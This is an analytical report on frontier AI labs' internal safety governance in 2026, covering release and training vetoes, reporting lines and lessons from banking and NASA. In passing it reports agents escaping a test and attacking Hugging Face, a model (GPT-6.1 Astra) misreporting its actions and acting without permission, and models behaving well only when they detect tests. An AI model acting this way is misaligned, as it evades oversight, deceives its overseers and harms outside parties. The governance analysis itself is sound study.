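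Robinson resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, learning from what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. In an interview reproduced in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots, whose bad answers do limited damage before someone corrects them. Agents act in the world, and he thinks they require far more rigour and redundancy than OpenAI was on track to provide.

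Robinson argued that learning from failures guarantees that some will occur, and that each becomes more dangerous as models improve. His examples were the Hugging Face breach and the September run that did not stop automatically. Globes reports that he also cited Anthropic's admission that faulty settings had disabled some of its protections, because he sees the problem as coming from a fast and flexible way of working rather than from one careless company. Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, had warned that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. Robinson wrote that if this is possible, "the time for trial and error is over", since the company might get no chance to learn from the mistake.

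Robinson wants AI developers to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he called for layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's error cannot cause a disaster. He said governments could make this an expectation. But according to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, he thinks the problem lies deeper than specific rules or new laws. Tom's Hardware reports that he considered staying to fight for a different culture but decided the company's pace made this nearly impossible.

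Robinson does not think barriers will be enough. A sandbox is of limited use if the model is better at escaping than engineers are at containing it, so a very capable model would have to be disposed to behave well even when nobody is watching. Tests may not show whether it is, because a model that detects a test can behave well just for the test. He concludes that developers need new science before they build systems much more capable than today's.

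OpenAI did not accept that it had lost control of the pace. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, told the interviewer's programme that the company was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, published a fuller reply, in which the company said it does not hesitate to pause training or delay launches when necessary.

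There is evidence for that last claim, since OpenAI had halted training after the September failure and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The reply is less convincing as an answer to Robinson, because OpenAI made most of the improvements it listed after things had gone wrong, which is the habit he criticised. To answer him, the company would have to show that it now finds such faults before an agent does.

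Robinson's comparison also has a weakness. Aviation and nuclear power learned much of their caution from accidents, so they are poor examples of industries that managed without trial and error. They could learn this way because the damage from each accident, however terrible, was limited. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how likely an irreversible AI failure is, and how soon it might happen. Someone who thinks such a failure is decades away could accept his criticism of OpenAI's procedures and still prefer to fix them one failure at a time.

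His old job gave him a good view of how the company prepared and explained launches. Although the press called him a "safety lead", he had a less direct view of the containment work that failed in July, so his essay should carry less weight on engineering details than an account from someone who had built the test environment.

### Keeping the two kinds of work apart

When a model fails a test, people who both wrote the rule and ran the test can still get the model approved by relaxing the rule or finding fault with the test, and either step may look reasonable on its own. Separate teams make this harder because the engineer has to defend the result to someone who did not produce it, and the rule-writer has to defend the rule to someone who knows what applying it involves.

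Keeping the roles separate also protects measurements from the influence of people with other duties. A lobbyist who has just told a senator that the company's models are safe has reason to hope for a low score, and a lawyer may prefer vague wording in a report that could end up in court. Either could influence a result without being dishonest, just by sitting in the meeting where colleagues decide which of two defensible numbers goes into the summary.

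Policy staff and engineers may misunderstand each other's work. A policy drafter who has never run an evaluation can set a deadline that forces engineers to test less thoroughly, or write "meaningful" without realizing that somebody will have to define it numerically. Engineers who never see the threat model can spend months perfecting a test of something that no longer matters. People who have done both kinds of work catch such mistakes early. They are also valuable during an incident, when a responder has to understand the technical fault and know who must approve a restart.

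Robinson had led the drafting of the framework, so he knew the purpose of each clause when he oversaw reports on whether models met it. But he was also explaining to the public how OpenAI had satisfied a document he had helped write, and someone new to it might have noticed sooner if its requirements were too weak.

The case for combining the two kinds of work is strongest before a test is run. Engineers should help word the threshold, and framework staff should help choose the pass mark and say in advance how they will treat an unclear score. Once the score is in, the people who produced it should not be able to change the rule or the pass mark on their own. Under this restriction, most staff could do both kinds of work, and a small company would not need two full departments. It would need at least one person who had no part in the test, enough technical knowledge to follow it, and no launch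 of their own that depended on the result.

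## Who can stop a release or a training run

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release a model. Safety staff can recommend against a release, and the board can reverse the decision. Authority over training is less settled. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI first proposed that its head of safety should be able to veto a training run.

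### Advice, approval, veto and oversight

Decision-makers must hear an adviser but can ignore the advice. Work that needs someone's approval cannot start until that person says yes, while work subject to a veto goes ahead unless someone says no. If the reviewer is ill on launch day and nobody stands in, a launch that needs approval waits, but one subject only to a veto goes ahead.

An overseer can question or reverse a decision that others have made. Reversal works for a chatbot, which the developer can withdraw a week after release. It works much less well for model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, or for an agent that has escaped from a test.

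### How OpenAI decides on a release

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Before a release, staff send the Safety Advisory Group the Capabilities Report and, if the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk.

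The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". For instance, if a filter is weak, the group might propose releasing the model only to vetted customers instead of delaying it for everyone.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI adds that the group cannot "filibuster", because company leaders can decide without its participation. The group does make some decisions itself, such as whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

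OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members and its chair, who settles disagreements among them. Members serve for one year unless the leaders reappoint them, so a chair who opposed several launches could lose the post without anyone having to give a reason. This is a weakness in the design, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has removed a chair this way.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. To intervene, the committee has to learn of a problem in time, but the Preparedness Framework sets no deadline for telling it about a decision.

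OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of any model at the Critical level, the category for the most dangerous models, until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified any and expected to update the framework before it had such a model. In August 2026, it announced that Astra might have reached that level. Almost two weeks later, the company was still preparing the next version of the framework, eWeek reported.

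OpenAI paused a significant number of jobs on Astra until they met new security requirements and let others continue under those requirements. Someone must have judged that the new controls met a standard that the published framework had not specified. OpenAI does not identify that person or group in its account of the changes.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic gave its Responsible Scaling Officer more formal power than OpenAI gives its advisory group. The officer approved training and deployment decisions under the policy, oversaw its resources, interpreted unclear passages and received reports of non-compliance. The officer and the chief executive together made the final judgement on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate.

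Anthropic also required both of them to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust is a body of outsiders that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* likewise lists escalation to the board and the trust for high-risk cases.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy matters because the officer's power to approve depends on what the policy requires. An officer who can enforce a firm rule against releasing a model is in a stronger position than one who must apply non-binding goals.

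Under Google DeepMind's approach, as quoted in the same comparison, staff write a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve it. The company gives three examples of these bodies, joined by "and/or": its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. This wording leaves unclear which council must agree and whether one refusal is enough to block the plan. The councils approve the response plan, which is not quite the same as approving the launch.

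Arrangements for stopping a release or a training run have become more specific over time. In an early comparison of three companies' policies, METR found that all three companies had conditions for halting development and deployment but only intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

### A disputed release

In a hypothetical case, a new model has reached the High threshold in biology. The technical safety lead's red-teamers get past the biology filter in 8 of 100 attempts, and the lead wants four weeks to fix it. A competitor has just launched a similar model, and the chief executive wants to release the new model on Friday.

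At OpenAI, the red-team result would go into the Safeguards Report. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group agrees with the lead and recommends waiting or releasing only to vetted laboratories, but the chief executive rejects both options. OpenAI's framework forbids the release of a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it also lets the chief executive accept the risk that remains. The chief executive can therefore argue that the release complies with the framework because a filter that stops 92 of 100 expert attacks is sufficient.

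The competitor's launch would not in itself justify weaker safeguards, and OpenAI's other conditions for weakening them would be hard to meet by Friday. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the other model is as dangerous and lacks comparable protections. It could then lower its own requirements only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

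The lead's objection would be recorded in writing. OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, but OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also promises to record why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that justification.

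A lead who has been overruled can use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which is open to any employee who suspects a violation of the framework or is worried about how the company applies it. OpenAI says it will investigate and correct any violation it confirms. But an investigator might find no violation, because the framework gives the chief executive the right to decide. The lead would have a better case if someone had removed the 8% figure from the report before the group saw it. The board committee is more useful for a disagreement about the decision itself, because it can judge whether the decision was wise as well as whether it followed the procedure.

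Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the lead would mainly have had to convince the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer and the chief executive made the decision jointly, with no rule for breaking a tie, so the officer's refusal should have blocked the release. If both favoured release, the board and the trust would have seen their decision and the evidence before Friday.

Staff who suspected a breach of the policy could report it anonymously to the officer. Anthropic also promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them take complaints about the officer to a board member. This gave a technical lead a better chance of stopping the release, but it depended heavily on the officer. If the officer was mistaken, or too close to the chief executive, the lead would have to rely on the board, which had only days to act.

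### Why training and internal use are harder to govern

Reviewers can insist on seeing the evidence before a release date, but a training run has no equivalent deadline. The model changes throughout the run, so Monday's test results may no longer be accurate by Friday. OpenAI's framework allows for tests on a saved copy partway through development if the company expects a severe risk before release, but somebody has to predict that risk and choose which copy to test.

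Evidence about an unfinished model also goes out of date quickly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case in terms of deploying a system in a given context. During training, engineers have to make the argument about a model that is still changing. They can argue that the containment would hold against the current model, but they also need a margin for what the model may learn before the next test.

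The number of decisions is another problem. A company may release a few major models a year, and its leaders can spend days on each. It may start a great many research jobs in the same period, most of them harmless. Leaders will probably stop reading carefully if they review every job, but if they review only those that researchers consider dangerous, they will miss the dangerous ones that researchers wrongly consider safe.

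Internal deployment can spread without anyone making a clear decision. Ten researchers might try a model, then a hundred, and after a month most of the company depends on it. For a model with High hacking ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", but its framework does not define "large-scale". For a model with High biological ability, it requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. This makes some sense, since employees are less likely than anonymous customers to build a weapon, but it relies more on vetting staff.

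After a model is released, customers complain about failures, competitors run their own tests, and journalists publish the model's embarrassing answers. Fewer outsiders can notice a failure before release. During training, most of the people who can see a problem also want the run to finish, because they may have spent months preparing it and idle machines cost money.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

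On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on the safety documentation it wants for frontier reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, the guidelines recommend that several senior managers review the safety case and that each be able to veto the training run. These managers include the research lead or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI said it had begun implementing the recommendations.

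If OpenAI adopts this rule in full, its head of safety will have more formal power over a training run than over a release, because the published framework lets the chief executive overrule every safety adviser on a release. The strength of the veto over training runs will depend on whether the chief executive can override it or replace the person who used it.

Giving several people a veto is safer than giving it to one only if they can catch different mistakes. Suppose each of three managers would spot half of all dangerous training runs. If their judgements are independent, all three will miss one dangerous run in eight. If they all rely on the same flawed report, they might miss half. More vetoes also stop more harmless work. If each manager wrongly blocks 5% of safe runs, again independently, together they will block about 14%.

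In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi supports having many veto points but would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that veto power is not confined to one level of management. Engineers who work with the model every day may know about faults that never reach an executive. A large company could hardly let any one of hundreds of employees stop a run permanently, but it could let any of them pause one for a day while someone senior looks at the evidence.

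OpenAI also wants to hold the managers who run the training accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to fix problems early, but it could also give them a reason to describe an incident as minor, so someone else needs to classify it. The guidelines include audits and written dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which reviewers imagine before the run starts that it has gone wrong and explain why.

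The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them. These records are useful when people later disagree about what happened. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a limit above which the model cannot proceed. A limit chosen in advance is harder to dispute than an engineer's unease, but it depends on accurate measurement.

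According to 凤凰网, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This proposed rule would not have prevented the September failure described earlier, because a reviewer acknowledged the alert and the run still continued. Preventing it would have required a run to pause automatically unless someone cleared the alarm. OpenAI's August procedure comes closer, because it expects staff either to clear the alarm or to pause the activity.

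The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not pre-training or deployment, whether internal or external. OpenAI wrote in November only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" be involved in its reviews between stages, which leaves it unclear when the group must take part.

### Who stopped work in 2026

OpenAI stopped training or held back models several times in 2026, and Anthropic delayed training at least once.

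| Company and time | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July breach | Research use of frontier models that could run code or use tools with internet access | Until each type of job met new security requirements |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Still on hold at the time of the announcement |
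| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| Anthropic, reported by 1 December | Pre-training of new advanced models | Six weeks |

Nobody has publicly identified the person who ordered any of these stops. OpenAI announced the August pause in a post signed only with the company's name. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, but does not say who approved the restart. Restarting can be a harder decision than stopping, because someone has to judge that the repair is good enough.

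OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal. The model was less honest with users about what it had or had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. thezvi quotes the interview and notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business.

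Jain explained the decision, but she may not have made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had designated would have had the authority to decide. It is also unclear whether the framework required the decision. Deception is not one of its three main categories of danger, but OpenAI can use evidence that a model is honest to argue that its safeguards are sufficient, and worse results would weaken that argument. Altman's description suggests a simpler reason, that customers would not have liked the model.

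The cancelled release is good evidence that an OpenAI safety finding can coincide with a real commercial sacrifice. But the sacrifice was limited, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to use the same base model for later versions. A harder case would be a model with ambiguous test results that OpenAI badly needed to release.

The training pauses set developers back more. OpenAI has said that halting training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic said that its six-week delay was unrelated to any safety incident, which makes it a rarer kind of decision.

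### What the law requires inside the company

Frontier AI laws protect some employees who report dangers and require companies to have procedures, but they do not generally give a safety lead the power to stop a release or a training run.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes internal roles in the most detail. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code separates four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that management, and providing assurance that it works. The executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. A company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

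The code's duty to provide resources addresses a common weakness in safety posts. A lead who has to approve a biology safeguard has no real authority without the machines to test it. The code doesn't set an amount, so a company and its regulator could still disagree about how much is enough. Companies should also let staff challenge decisions about risk, tell them each year about the whistleblower policy, and not retaliate against those who use it.

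California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to describe the internal governance that puts their safety framework into practice. They must also explain how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law lets developers choose who makes that decision.

SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. They may also report violations of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and share reports with officers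 and directors at least quarterly. The technical lead in the hypothetical case would be covered, but a salesperson who found the same problem might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Quarterly reporting is too slow to stop a release that is days away. The law is more useful for lasting problems, such as a company repeatedly running tests without the containment its framework describes. It also makes it riskier for the company to fire the person who complained, although a court may take years to decide why the company fired them.

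New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. To meet the shorter deadline, someone inside the company has to classify an event quickly and have the authority to report it to the state. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor could check whether an advisory group saw the red-team results before a launch, which outsiders can rarely learn from a system card.

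*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after SB 53 passed, argues that California's implementation of the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The effect on technical leads will depend largely on whether regulators accept a general description of "internal governance" or ask who refused what and when.

### OpenAI's legal framework

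OpenAI responded to these laws with its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. The framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

A regulator can use this to identify which company to pursue, but it gives an engineer little help in finding the person who can stop a model. OpenAI writes that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but it does not name the person who makes that judgement. For more detail on deployment decisions, it refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework, which gives the chief executive or a designated person the final say. The public document only summarises OpenAI's framework under the European code, so the full version may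 assign the roles more precisely.

The two documents also differ in scope. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An accident that could kill 200 people would count under the legal framework but not the Preparedness Framework. A technical lead who wants to object to a release needs to know which one applies.

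The legal framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. That fits the behaviour of the agents in the July breach quite well. It would fit less well if an employee used an unreleased model to plan an attack, since the danger would then come from the employee.

The Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness can all propose updates to the document, as can other executives, including the heads of security, compliance and legal affairs. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary, so a safety lead could propose a stricter rule but would depend on lawyers to add it. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board for oversight, and OpenAI must publish them with reasons within 30 days.

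### Limits from outside

Courts might also stop development. In late September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until it had guardrails approved by a third party, according to thezvi, who adds that some commentators doubted the request would survive a free-speech challenge. Unlike internal advice, such an order would bind the chief executive. But a judge would have to rely on experts to decide whether a new safeguard was good enough, and a state may learn of a dangerous training run only after it has ended.

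By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called for industry-wide thresholds on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before a model passed a threshold, its developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests focusing on whether people can still monitor what the model does.

Such a rule would help a technical lead who wants to delay a run, because the chief executive could no longer argue that competitors would go ahead. It would need a measure that works across companies. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot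 verify the scores OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. OpenAI has left open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

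## Should safety teams report to the head of research?

OpenAI's safety teams report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, who reportedly reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed giving the head of safety a veto over training runs, but using it would mean blocking work run by the head's own managers. OpenAI says this arrangement involves safety staff in decisions earlier, while critics expect it to make them lenient. Both effects are plausible, but they matter for different jobs. Engineers who build safeguards probably gain more than they lose by working inside research, but the people who judge whether a model may proceed should report to someone outside it. Most of the quantitative evidence for separating reviewers from research comes from other industries, and only part of it applies to AI.

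### Three senses of independence

Safety staff have an independent reporting line if the people who run the work they review do not set their priorities, pay or promotion. They have independent resources if they control enough staff, computing power and access to models to do their job, and the teams they review cannot take these away. They have individual freedom to disagree if they can tell colleagues, the board or agreed outside parties that a model is dangerous without damaging their careers.

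A company can grant any one of these without the others. A head of safety who reports to the board but has to borrow computers from the research team can test only what researchers are willing to help test. A safety team with plenty of computers may still have a manager who softens its reports. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release regardless of what researchers think, but its members serve one-year terms, and company leaders decide whether to renew them.

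No employee is completely independent of the company. OpenAI offers equity to its preparedness staff, so a reviewer who delays an important model may reduce the value of their own shares, even if they report directly to the board.

### Three lines of defence

Many banks and other regulated companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". People in the first line run the business and own the risks it creates. Specialists in the second line set standards, monitor the first and challenge its decisions. Internal auditors in the third line check whether the whole system works and report to the board.

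Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He puts research and product development in the first line, functions such as risk management and compliance in the second, and internal audit in the third. The table extends his scheme to the safety jobs described earlier.

| Line | Task | Safety jobs at an AI developer | Natural manager |
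|---|---|---|---|
| First | Own and control the risk | Training models to behave well; building filters, monitors and secure test environments | Head of research or product |
| Second | Set standards, monitor and challenge | Setting pass marks, interpreting capability evaluations, reviewing safety cases | An executive with no model to ship |
| Third | Check that the rest works | Internal audit | The board |

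On this view, many people with "safety" in their titles belong in the first line, because a filter is part of the product, just as brakes are part of a car. The Head of Preparedness job that OpenAI advertised in December 2025 covered two lines, since the holder was responsible for both safeguards and the evaluations that show whether a model needs them.

The model is popular, but Schuett looked for high-quality studies of its effectiveness and found none. There was some research on internal audit. Extra lines can also make people less careful. A researcher who knows that two more groups will check a training run may check it less thoroughly, and those groups may assume that the researcher has already found the obvious faults.

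### The merger of July 2026

Chen announced the merger in a memo that WIRED reported on 10 July. One reason he gave was that the faster pace of models and releases had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS. He also told WIRED that safety work should be part of developing frontier models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, as Engadget reported.

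The merger may have changed less than the headlines suggested. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a little-known newsletter's summary of a report in The Information, Altman had given up direct oversight of safety and security some months earlier, with safety going to Chen and security to Greg Brockman, the president. If this is right, safety had lost its direct line to the chief executive before July. The merger then put Glaese between the safety teams and Chen, and gave safety and alignment research a shared manager one level lower. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research lead.

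Any reporting line puts a team closer to some colleagues than to others. Under the arrangement the newsletter describes, the nearest common manager of the safety and security teams was probably Altman. The staff who missed the warnings before the Hugging Face breach included security responders who did not know what another team had seen in May. Merging safety with research does little to connect safety with security.

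The breach is poor evidence for or against the merger. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, just after the reorganisation became public, and the earlier warnings came while Johannes Heidecke still ran safety systems.

### The case for integration

The argument for putting safety under research has three premises:

1. Many of the choices that determine how safely a model behaves come early in training.
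2. Staff outside the research organisation learn of those choices late.
3. A manager responsible for both research and safety can bring safety staff in earlier and give them more influence.

For example, early research choices can affect whether people are able to read a model's reasoning. Developers monitor many models partly by reading the "chain of thought" that the model writes before it acts. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by former OpenAI safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warns that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and quotes Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, as agreeing that the trend is negative. If researchers choose an architecture whose reasoning nobody can read, a safety engineer who hears about it a week before launch has few ways to fix the problem.

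Developers can make other important choices after training, such as adding a biology filter or limiting a risky feature to vetted customers. OpenAI could also have monitored the July hacking tests without changing how it had trained the models. So the timing argument is stronger for misalignment than for misuse. Someone who designs training rewards needs to be involved when researchers plan a run, while someone who builds an account filter may benefit more from having a manager in product.

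A company can require researchers to tell safety staff about their choices early without merging any teams. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, and that rule would work under any organisation chart. But researchers write down only what they think is worth recording, and one might mention to a colleague that a model has started looking for odd shortcuts long before putting it in a document. Such delays matter more when release cycles are short. If safety staff need a week to find out what researchers have changed, that takes up a quarter of a four-week cycle but less than a tenth of a three-month one.

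I think the premise about influence is the weakest. A shared manager can bring safety staff into an early meeting, but can also settle a dispute in favour of research without anyone outside the department hearing about it. If safety and research report to different executives, a serious disagreement is likely to reach the chief executive. Defenders of integration could reply that the chief executive knows less about the model and may make a worse decision, and that a manager responsible for both sides cannot blame another department when something goes wrong.

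OpenAI's conduct since July fits the optimistic view. Under the merged structure, the company paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests. However, it did so in the months after a very public breach, when it might have been more cautious under almost any structure. A better test would be a case in which safety staff changed an early training decision that they would previously have heard about too late, but OpenAI has not publicised one.

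### The case for separation

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Research managers bear a cost when a safety review delays their model.
2. Reviewers tend to be lenient when their budget and promotion depend on the people who would bear that cost.
3. Nobody else in the company is likely to notice the leniency in time.

Research managers also want to avoid a disaster, and a model that attacks another company embarrasses the people who trained it. But fixing a flaw is certain to cause a delay, even though the flaw might never have caused a disaster. Suppose a flaw has a 1 in 200 chance of causing serious harm and takes a month to fix. A manager who ignores it will look right 199 times out of 200, and may have changed jobs before any harm occurs. Much of the harm may also fall on people outside the company.

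A lenient reviewer rarely has to falsify a result, which many scientists would resign rather than do. They can decide that an ambiguous score is below the threshold, stop looking for a jailbreak a day sooner, or describe a failure as an artefact of the test. Each decision may be defensible, and the reviewer may not notice that all of them favour the manager who will write their appraisal.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and a board committee can also question a decision, but they rely heavily on reports from the safety teams. If an evaluation team leaves a worrying transcript out of its report, adding more senior readers will not fix the omission.

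A separate safety team may know less about the model than the researchers it reviews, which is a serious weakness. It can waste their time with demands that don't improve safety, and they may then tell it as little as they can. That risk is a reason to divide safety work by task instead of moving the entire department.

### Two OpenAI teams that closed

OpenAI's Superalignment team had unusually strong backing on paper. The company's chief scientist co-led the team, which integrated it with research at the highest level, and OpenAI promised the team its own share of computing power, 20% of what the company had secured by 2023.

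Jan Leike, the team's other leader, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", and said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for quite some time. He also indicated that his team had not received the promised computing power, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*.

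Altman reaffirmed the pledge that summer, after OpenAI had dissolved the team. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* describes it as at least 20% of the company's computing resources for safety measures, which differs from the 2023 promise. The amount could be much larger, because computing power grows, but it was no longer reserved for one team with one research problem. OpenAI could meet the new pledge partly by counting the machines that run filters for its products.

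Superalignment's history suggests that a prominent research leader cannot protect a safety team if others control the computing power. It is weak evidence on whether safety should report to research, because the dispute was about resources and OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute Leike's account. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. A safety team can therefore also lose independence to a department that does no research.

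The much smaller Mission Alignment team lasted from 2024 until OpenAI broke it up in February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, then became chief futurist and resigned in July, according to Gizmodo. The team did not approve models or build safeguards, so its closure is weak evidence about where reviewers should report. The Preparedness team would be a better test, but OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether it still existed after July.

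### Evidence from other industries

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored roughly 70 large US bank holding companies on how much power their risk managers had. A bank scored higher if, among other things, its chief risk officer was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee met often. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

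*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that US banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

Neither study was an experiment, so the results may reflect cautious boards that both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous loans. If so, giving the same officer to a reckless bank might change little. Banks also have decades of data on loan losses, while AI developers have hardly any on catastrophic failures. A bank that lends badly loses its own money, at least at first, whereas an AI developer's failure may mostly hurt others. That makes a strong internal reviewer more necessary but gives the company less reason to listen to one.

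The best evidence on leniency comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories. Auditors under the usual system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, but independent measurements found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

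This randomised trial supports a causal claim, but it changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. An AI company's safety staff are also in a different position from an outside auditor who needs to win next year's contract. The repeated measurements are the hardest part to copy, because there is no accepted way to measure how dangerous a model is, whereas an inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney twice.

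NASA offers a close comparison for engineers who work beside the people they review. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that safety staff were present in the discussions but passive. Their organisation depended on the shuttle programme for money and could not carry out its own detailed analyses.

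The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. The authority would also judge which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. It would have a separate reporting line, direct funding from NASA headquarters, and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

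One of the board's models was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the programme began. It had lost one since, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Submarines, crews and missions also changed over those decades, so the decline in losses cannot all be credited to SUBSAFE.

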